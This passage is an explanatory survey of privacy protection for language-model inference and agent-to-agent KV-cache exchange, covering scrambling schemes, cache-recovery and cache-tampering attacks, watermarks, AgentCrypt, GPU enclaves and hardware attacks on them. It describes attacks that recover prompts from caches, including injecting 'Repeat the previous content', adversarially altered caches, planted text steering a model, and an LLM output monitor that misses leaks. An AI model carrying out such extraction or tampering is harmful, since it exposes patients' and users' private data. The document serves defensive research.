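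### Cascade: giving each party only some of the tokens

The same team proposed Cascade, an alternative that does not rely on permutations. They describe it in *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), which presents the attack and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, and in a separate paper, *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025). Cascade divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties. One group of servers runs the parts of each layer that process each token separately, and each server in the group receives only some of the hidden states. A second group computes attention between subsets of tokens and returns partial results, which the first group combines.

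The calculations are almost the same as in an ordinary model, so accuracy does not drop. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade is up to 100 times as fast as secure multi-party computation and needs less than 1/150 of the traffic. All parties know the weights, so the scheme suits open models but not the medical company's private one.

The protection comes from the gaps between the tokens that a server can see. Suppose a server holds the hidden states at positions 3, 5 and 10. The hidden state at position 3 depends on the first three tokens, so the attacker has to guess all three together. The next steps require guessing two tokens together and then five. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the maximum number of trials is:

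V³ + V² + V⁵

With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the last term is about 10²⁷, far beyond any attacker's resources. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a gap of three tokens would be enough in practice. They also report that Cascade resists attacks that train a neural network to turn hidden states back into text.

However, their estimate assumes that an attacker tries every combination. In the original attack, a language model reduced the search to about 100 candidates per token. If it helped as much here, a gap of three would take about a million trials and a gap of five about 10 billion. Standard phrases in medical records could make the search even easier. The start of a prompt is also exposed because its first position usually holds a fixed marker. The server with the second position can therefore find the first real token by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

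Cascade also depends on its servers not pooling their data, since together they hold every hidden state. Even alone, each server has readable information about part of the prompt, unlike a server that holds only secret shares. Thomas and colleagues say they gave up cryptographic guarantees for speed.

### AloePri: a secret vocabulary

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, which researchers at ByteDance and Nanjing University designed for commercial AI services. Like STIP, AloePri transforms the data and the weights together, which the paper calls "covariant obfuscation". AloePri also disguises the tokens themselves.

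The hospital chooses a secret reordering of the vocabulary, so that "kidney" might become "Tuesday". It applies this reordering to the embedding table and the output layer, disguises all the model's weights and uploads the result. From then on, it sends and receives coded text. The server can use standard software, and the hospital doesn't need to take part in generating each token.

The disguise is necessary because the server could otherwise compare the uploaded model with the public one and find the reordering. AloePri combines several methods:

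- **Noise** changes the embedding table and, to a lesser extent, the output layer. At the recommended setting, the noise in the embedding table varies as much as the table's own numbers do.
- **Key matrices** mix the numbers in each hidden state. They come in pairs that cancel out, like the permutations in STIP, but also make each vector longer.
- **Shuffled attention heads** and reordered blocks within them make the attention scores harder to interpret.

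Lin and colleagues tested how much each method helps against an attack trained to recover tokens from a model's internal values. With noise alone, the attack recovered 40% of tokens from hidden states and 87% from attention scores. Adding key matrices reduced recovery from hidden states to 0.8% but left recovery from attention scores unchanged, because the matrices cancel out in attention. Shuffling the heads and blocks as well reduced both rates to zero.

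The vocabulary-matching attack was more successful. Here it tried to link each row of the disguised tables to a token in the public model. Recovery varied widely between models:

| Model | Tokens recovered | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.6% | 65.9 → 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671 billion parameters | 4.8% | 91.7 → 90.7 |
| Qwen3-MoE, 30 billion parameters | 5.9% | 84.8 → 84.5 |
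| Qwen3-32B | 19.6% | 89.6 → 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.1% | 87.6 → 84.6 |

The abstract's figure of less than 5% is for the DeepSeek model, which ran at about its normal speed. The attack recovered less than 3% of names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from any model. This measure was not designed to cover the names of diseases or drugs, which can be just as sensitive for a hospital. The attack recovered more than 30% of tokens from another model, Qwen2.5-14B, when the embedding table had half the recommended noise.

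Another weakness is that each token always has the same code, so a server that sees many prompts can count how often each coded token appears and compare the counts with token frequencies in ordinary text. Lin and colleagues tested this attack on medical conversations. The right token was among the attacker's top 100 guesses 16.5% of the time when the comparison text was similar conversations from the same collection, and 1% of the time when it was general web text. If the server learned the wording of one prompt another way, such as from a standard letter that the hospital sends to patients, it could recognise those tokens in every other prompt.

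Lin and colleagues also prove a theorem based on differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about an input. The limit is called a privacy budget, and useful budgets are usually in single digits. By their formula, the budget for disguising the model grows at least with the square of the vocabulary size. For 100,000 tokens, it is more than 100 billion, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the hospital also replaces some tokens at random. Those replacements then provide nearly all of the guaranteed protection. The evidence for AloePri therefore comes from testing it against attacks.

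The hospital also needs the model's original weights to prepare the disguised copy, so with AloePri the medical company cannot keep them secret from its customer. If several open models were used, the hospital could disguise each one and use the same secret vocabulary for those that share a tokeniser. Coded drafts could then pass directly between these models, which would solve the handover problem with less computation than encryption, but the servers would also see more text encoded in the same way.

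### Surviving known attacks and relying on a hard problem

The security of CKKS rests on a reduction, a proof that any practical way to distinguish the encryptions of two chosen messages could also be used to solve the Ring-LWE problem. Researchers can therefore concentrate on that one problem. As long as it remains hard, the proof also rules out practical attacks on the ciphertexts that no one has thought of yet.

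STIP, Cascade and AloePri have no such reduction. Lin and colleagues say AloePri is meant to protect against attackers with limited abilities, not the strongest possible ones, and they believe their tests include almost all the known threats to schemes of this kind. But a new attack needs only to exploit some pattern that the scrambling leaves intact, as sorting did with permutations.

A scrambling scheme can be broken even if it has a large number of possible keys. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles by looking for common letters and short words. Designers can fix each weakness as it becomes known, but a provider that kept earlier requests could still exploit the weakness in those requests.

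## Protecting the caches that models pass to each other

Models can also collaborate without exchanging text. The medical model could send its KV cache, the keys and values it stored while reading the record, and the checking model could continue from there. People can't read a cache directly, but someone who has both the cache and the model's weights can usually recover the prompt. Ordinary encryption can protect a cache sent between companies more reliably than the special methods researchers have proposed for disguising it, but it does not hide the cache from the company that receives it.

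### Collaboration without text

A model that reads another model's draft has to turn the text back into keys and values. LatentMAS, a system for groups of agents, skips this step. All its agents run the same model, so it can place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own in every layer. The receiver attends to this cache as if it had processed the text itself. Cache-to-Cache connects different models through a projector, a network trained to convert one model's cache into the other's format. KVComm passes on the cache from only some of the layers.

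A cache can carry much more information than a short message. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, divided the evidence for 7,405 questions among several copies of Qwen3-4B, which reported to a coordinating copy. The coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one 45.0% of the time when it received caches and 24.4% when it received brief text messages. The caches averaged 134 megabytes per question.

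Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested in August whether such gains come from what the sender worked out about the question. They replaced the cache with one from a different question and measured the change in accuracy. The effect depended on whether the receiver needed the sender's information:

- **Needed.** The sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to match a word to its name. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache from a list that did not contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing.
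- **Not needed.** On standard maths and science questions, using another question's cache changed Qwen3's accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS reports over text.

On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered scores by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have needed a well-formed cache, whatever its content. In a test where the receiver needed the sender's information, KVComm passed on part of it, and the released version of Cache-to-Cache passed on none that Cheng and colleagues could detect.

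A checking model that already has the patient's record would therefore gain little from the medical model's cache. It would gain more if the medical model had also read something the medical company wants to keep confidential, such as unpublished trial data, because the cache would then contain that information too.

### Recovering a prompt from its cache

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, assume that the attacker has the cache and the model's weights, or the weights of the public model it came from. A cloud provider could be in this position even if the model runs in protected hardware, because operators often store large caches outside it. The receiving company in a system like LatentMAS always is, since it runs the same model as the sender. There are three attacks:

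1. **Inversion** reverses the calculation that produced the keys. If a hidden state was multiplied by 3 to give 12, it must have been 4. This works only if the weight matrix can be reversed, which is rarely possible in newer models because their keys have fewer numbers than their hidden states. It also needs the first layer's cache, because later layers mix information from several tokens.
2. **Collision** is the vocabulary-matching attack applied to keys instead of hidden states: the attacker tries likely next tokens until one gives a close match. The cache of any single layer is enough.
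3. **Injection** loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content."

The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the calibrated version of the collision attack, the attacker first runs known prompts through the model to find out how close a true match should be.

| Model attacked | Weights the attacker has | Inversion, first layer | Collision, last layer | Calibrated collision, last layer | Injection |
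|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | The same | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.07 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The original model's | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The last row shows that the attacks fail without closely related weights. The medical company could therefore protect its caches somewhat by keeping its weights secret, but fine-tuning a public model is not enough. If it kept its weights secret, it could not share caches directly with the checking company, which would need the same weights to use them.

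### A disguise that reuses its secrets

Luo and colleagues also propose a defence, KV-Cloak. Serving software stores a cache in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, with one row of numbers per token. KV-Cloak turns a block V into:

C = S P (V M + A)

The secret matrix M mixes the numbers within each row, A adds a marker of large numbers to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S mixes the rows with each other. To use the cache, the software reverses S, finds the marker, and removes it. It can leave the rows shuffled because each key already contains its token's position.

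KV-Cloak lowered the similarity scores of all three attacks below 0.1 without making the model less accurate. It took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45% of the time needed to process the prompt. In the same test, AES, the standard cipher for stored data, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte. The test used no custom GPU code. The argument for KV-Cloak's security relies on the number of possible shuffles, about 21 trillion for a block of 16 tokens.

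*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around the shuffling. KV-Cloak picks a new P for every block but reuses S, M and A. The attacker, who might work for the company storing the caches, sends a prompt that repeats one token many times. In the first layer of the models tested, a token's value vector depends only on the token, so all the rows in a block are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker's position varies, so there are 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion.

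Here is a small version with two tokens per block, one number per token and no M. The marker adds 10 to one of the numbers. S turns a pair (x, y) into (0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker repeats a token whose value is 5 and sees two different results:

- marker on the first row: (15, 5) becomes (13, 9)
- marker on the second row: (5, 15) becomes (15, −5)

The attacker then works out the secrets:

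1. Subtracting one result from the other gives (−2, 14). The 5s cancel, so this is the effect of moving the marker. S preserves lengths, and moving a marker of size m changes the pair by a length of m√2. The length of (−2, 14) is 10√2, so the marker is 10.
2. Adding the two results gives (28, 4), which must be what S does to (20, 20). S therefore turns (5, 5) into (7, 1).
3. Subtracting (7, 1) from (13, 9) leaves (6, 8), which is what S does to (10, 0). This gives the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The second result gives 0.8 and −0.6 in the same way.

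Suppose the hospital's block is stored as (11.8, 12.4). Reversing S gives (17, 2). Removing the marker leaves either 7 and 2 or 17 and −8, and the attacker looks up the values in both pairs in a table of every token's value. If only the first pair is in the table, the attacker knows both tokens but not their order.

The full attack also works out M from the known value vector of the repeated token. In tests with one small model, a 2,048-token prompt was enough to find the secrets in all 100 trials. Yi and colleagues then recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, using 11 models.

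The order within each block is harder to recover. A language model put 28.6% of tokens in the right position and reconstructed only one of 602 prompts exactly. Scrambling the order may not protect the hospital much, since a set of 16 tokens that includes the patient's name and "dialysis" is revealing in any order. An attacker who knew the rest of the request and had 100 candidates for a private detail, such as a password or medical record number, picked the right one 97.5% of the time using the recovered tokens.

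The attack works only if the attacker's prompt and the hospital's prompt use the same secrets. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services would allow this. Replacing S, M and A reduced recovery to 0.4%, but only until the attacker sent a new test prompt. Luo and colleagues had added the marker partly because shuffling has no effect on repeated tokens, but the marker's movement reveals the secrets. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November 2026.

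Repeated tokens also reduced the number of distinguishable shuffles in PermLLM and in an implementation of token shuffling by Thomas and colleagues. Yi and colleagues did not recover prompts from either system, and doing so would require a separate method for each to find the remaining secrets.

### Training a filter against an eavesdropper

KV-Cloak is meant for stored caches, and the receiver has to remove the disguise before using a cache. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit what can be recovered from the cache the receiver uses. Before sending its cache, a model applies a transformation trained to keep what the task needs and remove the sender's private input.

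The training sets two networks against each other. A decoder tries to reconstruct the private input from the transformed caches, and its loss L_rec is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true input. If it gives the patient's real diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The decoder learns to make L_rec small, while the transformation learns to minimise:

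L_task − β L_rec

L_task measures how poorly the agents perform their task, and β sets the weight given to privacy. The decoder takes several training steps for each step of the transformation, so that the transformation always trains against a reasonably strong decoder. In the full version, the decoder receives every cache the agents exchange.

With four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence, LCGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 21.6% on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. The agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise instead reduced the success rate to 33.2% and helpfulness to 0.29.

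More than one attack in five still succeeded. In a separate test, stronger decoders raised the success rate from 28.5% with a simple two-layer network to 36.5% with a four-layer transformer. The exact figures are uncertain because even the weakest decoder in that test exceeded the 21.6% reported for the same model and benchmark, and the helpfulness and attack success rates reported for LLaMA-8B are identical on two different benchmarks.

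A trained decoder's failure is also weak evidence that other attackers would fail. The transformation learns to defeat the decoder it trains against, and someone could later train a larger one on more data. A receiver with copies of the sender's model and the transformation could run candidate prompts through both and look for a match, as in the collision attack.

### Altered caches

An attacker could also change a cache to mislead the model that receives it. Brito and Baquero tested this on 65 questions with the evidence divided among several models. Each model sent the coordinator its cache and a short readable statement. The attacker altered part of one model's cache, and a filter looked for caches with unusually large numbers:

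| Change to one model's cache | Correct answers | Caches the filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | – |
| Random numbers | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Numbers multiplied by eight | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Random numbers of normal size | 35.4% | 0 of 65 |
| Numbers of normal size, chosen to cause errors | 7.7% | 0 of 65 |

The filter caught the cruder harmful changes, and leaving out the altered caches restored accuracy. The last attack needs full access to the coordinator's model to calculate which numbers will do the most damage. Checking the readable statements didn't solve the problem, because a harmless statement can accompany an altered cache.

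An attacker can save work by reusing the same change. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes earlier work that averaged the differences between normal caches and ones produced under a text attack. When added to caches for questions that the attacker had not used to calculate it, this average kept 92% of its harmful effect.

A message authentication code (MAC) can detect changes made to a cache after it leaves the sender. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the cache, the sender's identity and the session. The receiver has the same key and computes a different tag if anyone has changed the cache. Brito and Baquero tested their version on recorded descriptions of caches because they had not saved the full caches from their earlier experiments. It accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. In separate tests on real numbers, the MAC detected a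 change to a single value.

KVMARK puts the check inside the cache as a watermark. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 positions in each vector and a pattern of plus and minus signs. The sender adds a small number at each selected position, positive or negative according to the pattern. To check the cache, a verifier multiplies the values at these positions by the same signs and adds the results. The watermark's contributions are then all positive, while the original values mostly cancel out. The key can also depend on the question, so an attacker cannot reuse an old cache with a new question.

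In a test with four agents, the verifier detected the watermark in all 1,500 handoffs, and no wrong key passed. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by −2.0 to +1.2 points, which could be chance. The watermark can also show where a cache was altered. When Beheshti and Xu added noise to the values in 17 of the 36 layers, the scores for exactly those layers fell.

However, the overall score averages the key and value scores, and a cache passes if that average exceeds 0.01. In that test, the intact keys scored 0.433, which would keep the average at about 0.2 even if the values scored zero. Detecting the noise therefore required comparing each layer's score with its normal value. A MAC would have rejected the cache without that comparison.

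A MAC cannot stop a compromised sender, because the sender can sign a harmful cache. Beheshti and Xu present the KVMARK watermark as a defence against such senders, but each agent holds its own watermarking key, so a compromised sender could also watermark a harmful cache. In their threat model, they describe this case as only "partially addressed".

### Encrypting a cache on its way

Authenticated encryption combines a cipher with a tag that lets the recipient detect changes. If the medical and checking companies shared a key, a network operator or storage provider could neither read a cache nor alter it unnoticed. The repeated-token attack would fail too, because a properly used cipher hides whether two rows are the same.

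Yi and colleagues built VEILKV, which encrypts caches with AES and ties each private cache to its owner and request. It rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter or misuse a cache, and every restored cache was identical to the original. With Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of up to 767 tokens, encryption took 0.10 to 0.56 seconds and decryption took 0.04 to 0.49 seconds, depending on prompt length. KV-Cloak took 0.03 and 0.05 seconds, respectively. An extra second per handoff would matter for a busy chatbot but would hardly be noticeable in a hospital.

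The protection ends when the checking company decrypts the cache, which it must do before its model can attend to it. With the cache and the weights, the company can then recover the patient's record, either with the collision attack or by telling the model to repeat what it has read. The tag shows that the cache came from the medical company unchanged, but not that the medical company computed it honestly. Hiding the cache from the checking company as well would require its model to compute attention on the encrypted cache, as *Cachemir* does within a single model.

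## Systems that let one trusted component read the data

Some systems let at least one component read the data, just as the checking company reads a decrypted cache, but restrict which component that is and what can leave it. They can run large models at or near ordinary speed. Their protection depends on that component, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that some of them use.

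### AgentCrypt

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, describe an encryption layer for AI agents that look up information for each other. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan, assume that any model will sometimes send private data to the wrong recipient. The revised version from 2026 has three levels:

- **Level 1:** agents exchange plaintext, which is acceptable for public information such as product prices.
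- **Level 2:** an agent retrieves individual items from a database, and only people entitled to an item can decrypt it.
- **Level 3:** the agent can also compute with the items, for example by adding or averaging them.

Someone must first label every cell in the database with a policy that lists who may see it. In one test database, all employees can see each other's job titles, but only an employee and the managers above them can see that employee's salary.

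AgentCrypt uses these policies as public keys through identity-based encryption, which lets any piece of text serve as a public key. The sender can therefore encrypt a salary under a policy without looking up each manager's key. A key-generation centre holds a master secret and issues the matching private key only to people whom the policy covers.

A wrapper, which is ordinary software around the model, records which cells the model has fetched and encrypts everything the model sends, so the model never encrypts anything itself. The wrapper is deterministic, meaning it applies the same rules whatever the model writes.

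An answer that draws on several cells inherits the intersection of their policies, so only someone entitled to see every cell can read it. Suppose Alice's manager can see her salary but not Charlie's, and requests Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and 0 otherwise. Alice earns $90,000, so an answer of 90,000 would reveal that Charlie earns more than $100,000. If the manager knew that Charlie earned less than $256,000, eight such questions would narrow his salary to within $1,000.

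With AgentCrypt, the request proceeds as follows:

1. The model fetches both salaries, and the wrapper records both policies.
2. The model works out the answer, which is either 90,000 or 0.
3. The wrapper finds who may see both salaries. A director above both employees may, but Alice's manager may not.
4. The wrapper blocks the message. If the manager somehow received it anyway, they would have no key to decrypt it.

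The block reveals nothing about Charlie's salary, because it happens whenever the model has fetched that salary, whatever the amount.

This rule would also hide harmless statistics, since few people are allowed to see every salary in a company. AgentCrypt therefore lets approved tools attach a looser policy to their results, so everyone can see an average, for example. But in a department of two, Alice could still work out Charlie's salary from the average and her own.

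### What the AgentCrypt tests measured

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested AgentCrypt on 914 scenarios and reported that private data stayed private in all of them. The agents gave the correct result in 84% of cases, weighted by the number of scenarios of each type:

| Type of error or attack | Scenarios | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of ordinary error, such as choosing the wrong database | 144 each | 94.5% to 98.6% |
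| Conditional questions like the one about Charlie | 40 | 100% |
| Posing as another user | 74 | 98.6% |
| Sending code to the wrong repository | 22 | 61.3% |
| Confusing similar names | 48 | 51.2% |
| Sending data to the wrong agent in a chain | 36 | 48.2% |
| Revealing details during a longer conversation | 34 | 10% |
| Copies of two real data-theft attacks | 12 | 0% |

(The table leaves out three smaller categories, whose results ranged from 52% to 67%.)

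The total of 914 includes the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. In the 338 attack and failure scenarios, the agents were correct only about 63% of the time. The collaborative tasks were among the hardest, which matters for a system whose router, medical model and checking model pass data along a chain.

AgentCrypt's perfect privacy score shows that the wrapper worked as designed, but it is little evidence of how the models behave. The security definition lets an attacker control everything the model writes, but assumes that the wrapper still follows its rules. Privacy then holds for all correctly labelled data, however badly the model behaves. In a separate test, the researchers removed labels and sent 120 queries about the unlabelled cells, and the system stopped before returning any data. AgentCrypt can't detect a wrong label, so if someone marked a diagnosis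 as visible to all staff, it would give all staff access to it.

At the standard third level, the model reads private cells in plaintext, so anyone who controls the machine that runs the database agent can read them. If the agent uses an outside company's model, that company can read them too. The hospital could run the agent itself and send the medical company the patient's kidney results without the name, but the medical company would have to decrypt those results to use them.

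For data that even the agent must not read, AgentCrypt offers homomorphic encryption. The agent computes on CKKS ciphertexts and uses a switching key to re-encrypt the result under the user's key. Users must not get the switching keys, because they could use them to recover the secret key for the whole encrypted database. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a small cloud machine. AgentCrypt reports no timings for its other options.

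### Confidential computing on GPUs

STIP offers a trusted execution environment (TEE) as an extra. A TEE can also protect a whole model and its data from the machine's owner. Running software in a TEE is called confidential computing, and cloud providers now rent out machines that extend a TEE from the main processor to the GPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel's version, TDX. The model runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the server's other software never receives. The links from the processor to the GPU and between GPUs are encrypted too, but data in the GPU's own memory is in plaintext. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the GPU blocks unauthorised programs from reading this memory, and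 that encrypting it would be too slow because the model's weights would have to be decrypted at every step.

Before sending anything, the hospital can check the machine through remote attestation:

1. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded at startup. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that Intel has certified. The GPU supplies a similar report under a key that Nvidia has certified.
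3. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
4. If everything matches, the hospital sends the record over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

Each of the three companies could run a model on such a machine, and the machines could check each other before passing on a draft. The record would be in plaintext on all three machines, but the companies' staff could read it only if they broke the protection or the approved software let them.

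Speed is the main advantage over encrypted computation. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured language models on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Standard software without their adjustments was 30% to 40% slower, and training across eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with 181 commands per token, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

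Older hardware and less careful tuning produce larger penalties. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that the first token took 22% longer with a seven-billion-parameter model and 28% longer with a 30-billion-parameter one. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% relative to the unprotected system. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, protected system.

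Even a 30% slowdown would raise the minimum time for the earlier three-model discussion only from 17 seconds to about 22, compared with 11 hours under homomorphic encryption.

### A model as the neutral party

A TEE hides a computation from the server's owner but does not control what the model writes. If the medical model received data from two hospitals, one hospital could ask it to repeat the other's records. Duddu and He (2026) address this in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* by adding controls on the output. The parties agree on a model, send it their data inside a TEE, and receive only its answer. Shumailov and colleagues had proposed the general idea in 2025, and Duddu and He built and tested a working version.

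For example, three hospitals might want to know which categories of drugs with a bleeding risk they all prescribe, without revealing their lists. Standard cryptographic protocols can find exact matches between lists, but recognising that two different drugs belong to the same category requires understanding what they are. A language model can read the lists in plaintext, make these connections, and report only the shared categories.

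The parties have to trust the makers of the hardware, the agreed model and the software around it, but not each other or the server's owner. Duddu and He also assume that the TEE has no side channels, which are indirect signs of the data such as timing or memory activity. But they do remove one such sign by generating the same number of tokens for every answer, so that its length reveals nothing.

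Two further measures limit what the model discloses:

- **Latent adversarial training** deliberately disturbs the model's hidden states in the direction most likely to make it reveal private details, then trains it not to reveal them.
- **A monitor**, which is a second language model, checks each answer before release. If it finds private details, it has the answer rewritten without them.

Duddu and He tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding categories that private sets have in common, and searching a private database. For the document task, the table shows how often an answer disclosed private details, including in paraphrased form, when the question was designed to extract them:

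| Model | No added protection | After training | After training and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

Across all three tasks, average disclosure with both measures was at most 5%. Duddu and He call this negligible, but a determined attacker could ask many questions, and one answer that discloses data might be enough. The monitor also missed some leaks, detecting only 75% of them in one test with OLMo-2-7B.

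The test has a more serious gap for a hospital, because it did not count disclosed diagnoses or drugs. Duddu and He counted only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic tool marked as private. They acknowledge that the true disclosure rate could therefore be higher, since any private details the tool missed were also left out.

The protected models usually performed their main task nearly as well as the originals, although Gemma's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated general questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

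The model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, while the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check the answer and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. Searching a database takes much longer because the model reads every record in a fixed order to hide which ones are relevant. This lowered an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. At about two to three seconds per record, searching 1,000 records would take roughly half an hour to an hour, although one pass can serve several parties.

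The system can also prove where an answer came from. The TEE signs hashes of the model, the inputs and the answer, which adds less than 0.2% to the running time. To save signatures, it can combine the hashes for four parties A, B, C and D in pairs:

root = Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D))

The TEE signs only the root. Party C receives D's hash and the combined hash of A and B, so it can recompute the root without seeing anyone else's data. Such a signature would solve the pharmacy's problem described earlier, since a patient who changed the dose on a prescription could not produce a matching signature.

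### Attacks on protected hardware

The systems that use TEEs are only as secure as the processors they run on. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build an interposer, a device that fits between a server and its memory and records the traffic, for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older PC chips avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that safeguard in its server chips so that they could protect a terabyte.

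To sign an attestation report, the processor uses a secret random number, a few binary digits at a time, to select entries from a table. Suppose it uses two digits at a time and the table has four entries. The attacker first learns what each entry looks like when encrypted:

| Digits | Encrypted table entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | a7 |
| 01 | c2 |
| 10 | 5e |
| 11 | 91 |

If the interposer then records 5e, a7 and 91, the secret number is 10 00 11. The attacker can calculate the attestation key from the full secret number and the finished signature.

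A stolen attestation key does more damage than access to one machine, because the attacker can use it to sign false reports for any computer, including an unprotected one. Chuang and colleagues also reused an Nvidia report from another machine and ran an unprotected language model service that passed both checks. The hospital would see valid signatures and send its record to a server the attacker could read.

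*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a related attack, Battering RAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest protected servers use.

A newer device can also change what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that takes minutes to install and discards selected writes to DDR5 memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so it doesn't detect the missing update. The researchers used this to switch an Intel-protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

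Intel and AMD say their server TEEs are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, Intel cannot repair the memory encryption with a software update and AMD plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the device. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a known data centre or on an approved list. The hospital then has to trust the data centre's staff, whom the TEE was partly meant to guard against.

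Other attacks need no physical access:

- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. During startup, the attacker redirects the security processor's memory traffic to another device, so a table that controls access to memory is never set up. The server's owner can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.
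- SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect a connection after the client has checked a genuine TEE, so that the client encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

The first two are especially relevant to a hospital that wants protection from the company running the server, because that company controls the server's software and could carry them out remotely.

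### What an attacker has to compromise

The three designs have different weak points:

| Design | Where the record is in plaintext | Ways for an attacker to read it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCrypt | The database agent's machine, and the recipient's after decryption | Control the agent's machine or wrapper, or obtain keys from the key-generation centre |
| Each model in its own TEE | Every protected machine that handles the record | Break one machine's hardware, forge an attestation report, or make a model reveal the record |
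| Trusted model environment | One protected machine | Break the hardware, forge an attestation report, or get private details past the training and the monitor |

An administrator of the machine running AgentCrypt's database agent can read the data without any special attack. This is acceptable if the hospital runs that machine, but not if the medical company does. With a TEE, the administrator would need one of the hardware or attestation attacks to read it.

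AgentCrypt protects data better than a trusted model environment or a TEE alone when an attacker has manipulated the model through its input, because the wrapper's rules don't depend on the model. The last safeguard in a trusted model environment is another language model, which can make mistakes, and a TEE alone doesn't check the output.

The hospital could combine the designs by running AgentCrypt's agent and wrapper inside a TEE. An administrator would then have to defeat the hardware's protections to read the database, and a steered model still could not send labelled data to someone without the right key. The key-generation centre would need similar protection, because anyone who had its master secret could produce every private key in the system.

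## Whether encryption protects against a compromised model

The August 2025 proposal promises that even a compromised model could not reach sensitive data. Encryption can keep that promise against a company that only spies. It does less against tampered weights, planted instructions or a server that departs from the protocol. The table assumes that the hospital holds the only key and decrypts the final answer:

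| Type of compromise | Can the attacker read the record? | Can the attacker change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The host copies everything it processes | No, apart from lengths, timing and traffic | No |
| Someone has tampered with the weights | Only if the answer carries details out | Yes |
| Planted text steers the model | Only if the answer carries details out | Yes |
| The server departs from the protocol | Possibly, by watching how the hospital reacts | Yes, unless the hospital can check the calculation |

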